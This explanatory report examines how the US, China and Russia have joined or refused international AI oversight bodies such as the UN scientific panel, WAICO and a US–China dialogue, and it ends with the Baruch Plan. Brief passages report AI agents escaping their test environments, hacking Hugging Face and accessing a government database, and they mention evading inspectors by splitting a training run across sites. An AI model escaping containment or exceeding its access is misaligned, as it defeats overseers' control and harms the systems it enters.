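# Participation of rival states in international AI verification and oversight bodies

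## What is an international AI verification body, and does one exist?

An international AI verification body is an institution that lets states check whether other states are keeping agreed rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Several international bodies discuss AI, study it or promote cooperation on it, but as of late 2026 none of them can send inspectors into a member state. A body with that power, often called "an IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, exists only in proposals.

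The demand for an international AI verification body comes from mistrust between rival states. Two governments may both prefer that neither builds some dangerous kind of AI system, yet each may build it because it suspects the other of cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players betray each other although both would do better by cooperating. The paper's solution is verification, which it defines as any process that lets states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Between rivals, the suspicious state must also trust the means of checking, because a process that satisfies only Beijing that Chinese laboratories are keeping a rule would not reassure Washington.

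That kind of trust requires giving an adversary access. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that states fear others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. Monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an adversary could exploit, a problem researchers call the transparency-security trade-off.

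In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's account mentions no way for either government to check the other's compliance. It is hard to see how Washington could confirm that a Chinese missile unit had kept a human in charge without examining the unit's software. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify, with "very limited" prospects today and "limited" ones even after five years of serious effort. The promise may be sincere and still worth having, but each side has to rely on trust or on what its spies can find out.

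### Four kinds of body

"Oversight body" is a loose term for any international institution that assesses, advises on or supervises AI. These bodies differ in their power over their member states.

A forum for talks has the least power, because governments choose what to disclose there. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on such a dialogue between the two leading AI powers, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The United Nations runs a much wider forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026).

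Scientific panels assess evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports to the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directs the panel to synthesise existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A panel that works from published research can describe where the technology is heading, but it has no right to demand a laboratory's records, and a government can withhold information by not publishing it. A late draft of the resolution from the UN (2025) also limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

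A cooperation organisation is more formal, with a treaty, a budget and a permanent staff, and it works on joint projects and common standards. The new one in AI is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the founding agreement article by article, lists WAICO's functions as matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source work, promoting global governance and cooperating with other organisations. The list does not include inspection, and the agreement covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the uses that most worry a military rival.

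An inspectorate is an oversight body whose staff may examine sites, equipment or records inside a member state. The working examples are outside AI, and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes two. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 international civil servants who enforce the ban on chemical weapons, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The IAEA's system, called safeguards, aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, inspectors compare the accounts with what is physically there, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

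States can inspect each other without an international organisation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that states inspected each other in 95% of bilateral cases. Institutional inspectors were used in 47.4% of multilateral cases. Treaties created some of these institutions, while in other cases the parties borrowed inspectors from an existing organisation.

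However, *Who watches the watchers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing past agreements, reports that wide multilateral regimes gave members more room to consult but weaker powers to inspect, while two-party regimes concentrated inspection powers. An AI body that included nearly every state could follow the same pattern, giving most members a voice but very little access.

No international inspectorate monitors states' AI activities, and no one is negotiating one in public. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that the UN was not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP before the November summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Some existing arrangements are somewhat like inspection. The European Union's AI Act is binding law,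 but it regulates companies in the EU's own market. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models from companies that agree to it. Neither arrangement gives anyone the right to enter a data centre in Shenzhen or Texas on behalf of a foreign government.

### One rule in five steps

The easiest way to understand an AI inspectorate's daily work is to imagine how it would apply a single rule. This requires a few terms from the field.

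A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Developers make it in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights make up the model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. Compute is the processing power that the chips supply, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Many proposals for verification start from compute because it is the most physical part of AI development. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board (a different group from the 40-member panel) that describes compute as traceable, hard to duplicate and dependent on a small number of manufacturers.

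Suppose states agree that none of them will allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on its territory without notifying the other parties. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the threshold needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 32,000 chips running for three months, or 16,000 for six.

In a **declaration**, a state tells the others where a training run will take place, who is responsible for it, when it will start, how many chips it will use and how long it will last. Private companies do most AI development, so each state would first need a domestic law requiring its developers to report this information to the government. The UN board's brief mentions one such scheme, a licensing system under which developers register large training runs. A declaration proves nothing on its own, but it gives other states specific claims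 to check, and it is easier to show that a specific claim is false than to confirm a vague suspicion.

**Monitoring.** The other parties, or a body acting for them, then collect the information on which a judgement will be based. States can gather some of it without help, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. A site with 32,000 chips needs enough electricity and cooling to be noticeable. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, including its investment in compute and power, and make it riskier to leave a site off the list. The methods do not reliably show what the chips are computing. A data centre training a new model may look much the same from orbit as one answering customers' questions.

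States have sometimes agreed not to obstruct this kind of monitoring. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, ten clauses forbade interference with national technical means and seven forbade concealment, all in bilateral treaties. An institution could add sources that require cooperation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud-use patterns and information that operators volunteer. They would make continuous monitoring the main part of a future regime and reserve visits for anomalies, requests from member states and routine checks of the largest facilities.

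If the power data suggest that a state has twice as many chips as it declared, inspectors can visit to count machines, compare serial numbers with purchase records and ask to see the operator's logs. But the rule concerns what the machines compute, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group behind the report by Harack and colleagues, an inspector in the same room learns essentially nothing about that without special tools. With full access to code, data and weights, the inspector might learn too much. Independent evaluators of commercial models rarely get this much access at present. Harack writes that developers generally let them put questions to a model and read its answers, but withhold the weights and training data.

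Researchers are developing methods to confirm claims about a computation without revealing its contents. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that a few years of intense work could change this. They want that work to happen, but they based their forecast on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. For example, ten buildings with 3,200 chips each might do the work of one large site, and inspectors who visited only the largest data centres would miss all ten.

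**Judgement of compliance.** Someone has to decide whether the evidence shows compliance. A training run may have gone 4% over the declared figure because the engineers restarted it after a fault, or two medium-sized runs may really have been one large run in disguise. Proving that an undeclared run took place requires finding it, but an honest state accused of hiding one has no single document that would clear it. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on who decides, how much certainty they want, and how much expense, delay and disclosure of secrets they will accept to get more. When two states inspect each other, each reaches its own verdict. An institution can place a neutral secretariat between them, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a state would have more difficulty dismissing the secretariat's findings as political.

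**Response.** The mildest response is to ask for an explanation. The parties may go further and demand a special inspection, publish the finding, impose sanctions or stop following the rule themselves. Between great powers, that last option probably matters most, since nobody can compel either of them. States have also sometimes failed to respond at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and demands a visit, tend to go unused when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They suggest that an unexplained anomaly in compute should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

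Timing is a harder problem for a notice rule than for many other rules. An illegal missile's owner can still destroy it under supervision after it is discovered, but if a three-month training run is discovered in the fourth month, the weights already exist and no inspector can be sure of having found every copy. Verification therefore has to work while the run is going on. Otherwise, the other side mainly learns that it is now free to do the same.

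### Domination claims

Parties to an agreement usually distrust each other because they fear cheating. A government may have a deeper suspicion that a rival's whole AI programme, or the rules proposed along with it, serves to keep others subordinate. A domination claim is a public statement that a rival is doing this. It may be true or false, and a government may make it sincerely or for advantage.

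Beijing and Washington each criticise the other over AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the day after the signing of the WAICO agreement, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, and said that AI development should not be one country's "solo". InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report on the event, sets these remarks against American controls on the export of advanced chips to China. In the same interview in which he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

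Bessent's statement fits the definition less neatly than Xi's because he spoke of danger but not subordination. However, his remedy is a lasting American lead, which is close to what Xi was objecting to. Claims like these change how officials interpret each of the five steps. For example, someone who expects domination sees a declaration of every large data centre in the country as a list of targets, while the government that asked for it sees a refusal as a sign of an undeclared training run.

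## Which AI bodies have the rival powers joined or refused, and on what grounds?

The United States has refused the United Nations' new AI bodies, which China and Russia both support. China and Russia also belong to WAICO, the cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but the United States does not. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold their own dialogue, without Russia. All of these are forums for discussion with no power to inspect members, so the three governments' choices among them are weak evidence of how any of them would treat an inspector.

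In the table, "outside" means only that a state is not a member. It may have declined to join, or it may not have been invited.

| Body | Powers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (appointed February 2026) | Reports once a year on existing research; cannot demand data or access | Voted against; two American experts serve on it | Voted for; two Chinese experts | Voted for; one Russian expert |
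| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first full session in Geneva, July 2026) | Governments exchange views | Objected to it as overreach | Voted for a text supporting it | Wrote the text supporting it |
| WAICO (founded July 2026) | Joint projects and common standards for civilian AI; no inspection | Outside | Founder and host | Founding member |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | Members compare ways of testing models; no power over one another | Founding member | Outside | Outside |
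| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Speaks for Chinese institutions abroad; no power over other states | Not open to states | China's own body | Not open to states |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (agreed September 2026) | Exchange of views and reports of incidents | Joined | Joined | Not a party |

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop better tests. The United States hosted the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding members were the European Union and nine states, including Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China or Russia. Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Foreign institutes can hold talks with the association, but foreign governments cannot join it. An inspectorate would need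 tests that both the United States and China accepted, and the experts who would have to design them work in separate organisations.

Most of WAICO's 29 founding members are from Asia and Africa. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted twelve Asian and ten African countries and also named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had publicly joined until the signing. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the agreement commits members to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Even if WAICO acquired inspectors, they would answer to an organisation based in Shanghai with no American member, so Washington would have little reason to believe them if they reported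 no violations at a Chinese laboratory.

### Washington's case against the UN panel

The clearest refusal came in February 2026, when the United States opposed the UN General Assembly's appointment of members to its scientific panel on AI. The Assembly can make appointments without a vote, as it did for two seats on another UN body at the same meeting, but the American delegate requested a recorded vote on the AI panel. The appointments passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

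The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and ...", an objection about sovereignty that would apply whichever other countries belonged to the UN. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. She also said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She said those regimes were "seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies".

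This objection doesn't fit the panel very well, because a body that summarises published research once a year takes no authority from anyone. A brief the panel published in September 2026 at worst embarrassed an American company, OpenAI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief covered how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

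The American position makes more sense as opposition to what might come after the panel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. An official who expects a panel to grow into a regulator has a reason to vote against it while it is still harmless. The concern has some basis, because supporters of international regulation often hope a panel will grow in this way. But the same objection would apply to almost any UN body on AI, however weak.

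Kratsios had been arguing against global AI governance for a year. In September 2025 he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 he told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future and that each country's representatives should make its laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

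The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objects to international governance efforts on similar grounds. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations", cultural agendas at odds with American values, and the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS also describes an executive order from the same month that promotes exports of American AI so that other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The order's stated purpose is to maintain American technological dominance. Chinese officials who accuse Washington of seeking dominance are therefore criticizing a goal that Washington has announced.

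Americans serve on the panel despite their government's refusal. Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, are members in a personal capacity. Their expertise may be enough for a review of published research without the government's cooperation, but an inspectorate would need the government to grant it access.

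China welcomed the panel, and its delegate asked the experts to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue". This request had little to do with verification, and support of this kind does not require Beijing to reveal military or commercial secrets.

### Russia's resolution of November 2026

Nine months later, a Russian resolution on the same UN bodies drew a much closer vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release of 25 November relayed by EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian officials counted 42 abstentions, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The General Assembly's plenary was due to take up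 the text in December.

Russia's 13-point resolution was, according to its title, about supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it and that China, India and Brazil voted for it. The resolution affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and called for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life, but it did not give anyone verification powers.

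Russia's stated reasons amount to a claim that a few countries and companies dominate AI. Its deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said that support for its resolution came from countries that wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that the resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies. Chumakov also insisted that Russia had kept politics out of the resolution. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark, since the states and corporations he had in mind were plainly American.

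The objections were narrower than those the United States raised in February. According to EconoTimes, the American delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Britain pointed out that a text needing a vote did not have consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

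States could therefore vote against this resolution and still accept the bodies named in its title. The EU had welcomed the panel's appointment in February and called on its members to protect their independence. Mexico voted for the Russian text but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue, a reason for staying away that is unrelated to rivalry. Of the three powers, only the United States opposed both the panel and the later text supporting it.

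### The slowdown proposal and the chip controls

China's best-known refusal of 2026 concerned a proposal from the American AI developer Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that month that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

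KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report, summarizes the reasoning in Amodei's essay. Amodei predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world" and wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

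These export controls are Beijing's most concrete grievance. A training run that takes three months on 32,000 chips would take about two and a half years on 3,200, and the developer's rivals would have moved on long before it finished. Developers can partly compensate by using more efficient methods or larger numbers of weaker chips, but the controls still determine who can work at the frontier and how fast.

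Amodei's proposals for a slowdown and chip controls fit together from an American point of view. If the leading country slows down, the one behind may catch up, and chip controls reduce that risk. But if both sides slow down while the controls stay in place, China has agreed to remain second. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that if the United States wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

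Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the way Amodei had talked about China. He said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he presented Beijing as the defender of cooperation. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, instead criticized the contents of the essay, which it called a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

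Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that may not have been a reply to Amodei. He accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He wrote that American companies' systems could find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking, and that foreign spy agencies were using AI to collect state data and trade secrets. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), the essay named six principal risks. Chen's ministry would probably vet foreign inspectors, and he already regards foreign data collection as an attack.

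Other Chinese complaints that month were about monopoly. When three American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". A few days before Amodei's essay, Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had described Western controls on chips and models as "small yards and high fences" in a state newspaper. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) presents his article as a demand from Beijing, but Liao, who runs a state research institute, was not announcing government policy. He proposed regulation centred on the UN and shared security protocols, so even his sweeping complaint about domination ended in a request for more international oversight.

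The American government rejected the slowdown too. On the same day as Guo's press conference, Trump called the demands for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Beijing, by contrast, feared that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. No government had offered China a treaty, an oversight body or any terms of inspection, so Beijing's reply shows little beyond its attitude to a slowdown combined with chip controls. Nobody knows how it would have answered an offer that also relaxed the controls.

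### What Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss

The United States announced the dialogue and incident channel eleven days after Guo's statement, just after a summit between Trump and Xi. Axios described the deal in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

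The dialogue's announced subject, the risks and benefits of AI, could cover nearly anything. The Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, calls the arrangement "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents", and the incident channel is its most clearly defined part. The channel meets a practical need because if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. Such accidents have happened. Two days before the announcement, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

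A report through such a channel proves little, since the reporting government decides what to include. But the victim of an intrusion has its own records. Beijing could compare an American account of a runaway agent with the logs of the Chinese network it entered, without inspectors entering either country. This limited verification would be a by-product of the incident, possible only after something had gone wrong and only where the damage crossed a border. If a training run stayed inside one country's data centres, the other country would have no such logs to check.

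The plan in September was for another exchange by November. Trump and Xi met that month and made the promise about military AI that Bessent reported, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate first session of the dialogue. Neither side has said that it raised verification in private.

The dialogue started with risks, benefits and incidents, but the promise shows that within two months the presidents were also discussing weapons. They might not have agreed so easily if either had asked for access to the other's military software.

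### Do governments that allege domination refuse to join?

China's complaints about domination in AI have not stopped it from seeking international cooperation. On 23 September its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" in the Security Council of a "quest for digital hegemony". CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), citing Politico, reported that in the same debate he asked states to build a global AI governance system as soon as possible. The dialogue with the power he had been criticising was announced two days later.

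Fu wanted the system to rest on consensus. In UN practice consensus usually means that no state objects, so a body that worked this way could not send inspectors to China without China's consent. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This matches what Beijing says, but so far it has supported oversight on terms that would let it refuse any particular inspection.

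Russia has likewise used the claim to argue for joining, with Chumakov presenting the UN as protection against a few dominant countries and companies. Smaller states have also combined suspicion with participation. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, backed calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Its worry about domination is close to Beijing's, and it used that worry to ask for conditions on a slowdown rather than to reject the idea.

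Ukraine is an even better test of whether fear of a rival's influence is enough to make a state refuse, because it was at war with Russia, whose expert was joining the panel. Ukraine's delegate said that the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, had close links with Russian state institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine had more reason than the United States to refuse on these grounds, but it abstained on the list of members and continued to support the panel.

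Lovelace said that authoritarian regimes might influence the UN panel, and the United States voted against it. Yet seven months later Washington set up a two-way dialogue with the Chinese government, so authoritarian influence can't explain why it refused one body and accepted the other. Control over the outcome is a likelier explanation. The United States lost the UN vote by 117 to 2, but nobody can outvote it in a dialogue between two states.

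In its 2025–26 session, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight when states build AI into the command of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both voted against it, as did France and Britain, which shows that opposition wasn't a matter of the rivalry with Moscow or Beijing. A year later, according to Bessent, Trump promised Xi something similar about military decisions in general. The two commitments are not identical, and Washington may have disliked details of the UN text for other reasons. Still, here too the American government seems to have objected less to the rule than to other states making it at the UN.

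States have also rejected oversight of military AI without accusing a rival of seeking domination. The United States and Russia both opposed a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed its committee stage by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In November 2026 the two countries and Israel opposed regulation at UN talks on autonomous weapons, which around 100 countries supported. The talks ended with a pledge to discuss new rules for another two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Large arms producers want fewer limits on developing such weapons, and two of them can oppose regulation together even while each accuses the other's side of seeking control.

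In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, although they were already competing over the technology and Beijing was already complaining about American restrictions. That March the United States led the UN's first resolution on AI, and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. China then sponsored a resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, with American support. The General Assembly adopted both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The largest change since then has been in Washington, where a new administration took office in January 2025 and stopped supporting UN work on AI. This reversal took less than two years, so a lasting perception of the rival can't explain it.

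In September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that called for compulsory testing of frontier systems before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Britain declined to sign. The article is not a reliable source (it dates from December but still describes WAICO as a proposal), so its account needs better confirmation. If the account is right, both leading AI powers stayed away the one time other governments raised the idea of an inspectorate. Britain has not accused anyone of seeking domination through the UN, so that concern may not explain every refusal.

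With so few bodies to compare, any pattern is tentative. The three powers have tended to join where they expect a friendly majority or can block a decision, and to resist where the rules would restrict their weapons. A government's claims of domination predict fairly well which of its rival's projects it will criticise, but poorly whether it will attend.

### Sincere fear or bargaining position?

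A government may accuse its rival of seeking domination because it believes the accusation or because making it helps in negotiations. A government that is bargaining might accept monitoring in return for the right concessions, while one that is afraid would want protection against the inspectors.

One reason to think the rival powers' objections are bargaining positions is that China has attached a specific demand to its complaint. While presenting China's resolution at the UN in 2024, Fu Cong opposed American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI and called on Washington to lift the sanctions, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. He said the measures would divide the world's standards and rules for AI. Claims about monopoly are also easy for diplomats to make, and they appeal to developing countries, whose votes carried Russia's resolution.

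In September 2026, Beijing went from denouncing containment to agreeing on a dialogue in under two weeks. The quick agreement does little to show that Chen's fear of American systems breaking into critical infrastructure was false. Trump and Xi had planned their summit before Amodei published his essay, and neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires China to reveal anything, so a frightened government would have accepted them too. Chen's fear is also a good reason to want a warning channel.

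There is also direct evidence that China's concerns are sincere. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", that he would keep it ahead, and that whoever wins at superintelligence simply wins. His government describes its export policy as aiming for technological dominance. Chinese officials would be careless to ignore such statements. Chen's concerns about the regime's security and foreign data collection also fit his ministry's ordinary work, so they are harder to dismiss as a performance for foreign negotiators. Lee told NPR that each country wants to ensure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

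The two readings probably apply to different complaints. Washington could relax its chip controls and investment restrictions, as Chinese diplomats have asked, and doing so might bring some cooperation. But more chips would not ease the security ministry's fear of espionage. Chen might find foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre even more alarming, because they would have more to see.

American claims deserve the same scrutiny. Washington has objected to authoritarian influence consistently enough that the objection may be sincere, but it also has commercial reasons to oppose standards written at the UN, because it wants the world to adopt American ones. Fu named measures that he wanted removed, while the Americans have said little about what they would accept. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might have left room for a different panel, but Kratsios ruled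 that out in September when he said that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control.

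## Why did the Soviet Union refuse the Baruch Plan and the Marshall Plan?

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority with its own inspectors. In 1947 it refused the Marshall Plan, American aid for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. Soviet officials described both as bids for American domination, and they probably believed it. But suspicion alone doesn't explain the refusals. In 1947 the Soviet government sent a large delegation to Paris to find out how much money was on offer, even though its diplomats were already warning that the aid was a tool of American control.

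### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the vote

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had dropped two on Japan the previous August, and the Soviet Union had then sped up its own bomb project. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up on 24 January 1946. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and for inspections to protect states that complied. It wanted the work done in stages, with each stage building confidence before the next began, but it did not specify whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

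The most detailed American proposal for international control of atomic energy was the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants assumed inspectors could not keep governments honest if the governments ran dangerous plants themselves. The report therefore proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-capable plants, and spread them across countries so that no state could seize them all if the system collapsed. Governments could still do research and run power stations.

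International ownership would have made inspection much easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a certain kind of plant, an inspector who found anyone else running one would not have to work out its purpose. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Famous Trials text), the committee saw little hope of security in an organisation that relied on national promises to "outlaw" atomic warfare.

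The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that the United States release its secrets gradually, at first disclosing only what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. This order of steps, which Moscow soon attacked, was in the American proposal before Bernard Baruch changed it.

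Baruch was a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the Commission. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. The earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch added penalties and wanted punishment to be "immediate, swift, and sure". Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

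Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Baruch Plan insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Baruch's speech was slightly vaguer. He said that one of the Authority's "earliest purposes" should be to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy, and he left the exact stages to a future charter. He was clear, however, that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and the parties had set the punishments for breaking its rules.

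Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty, which the UN catalogued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply to their work. In July Gromyko defended his treaty as the practical option and said that other countries' proposals only looked radical, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past). But the treaty would have given governments very little evidence of a rival's compliance beyond the rival's word.

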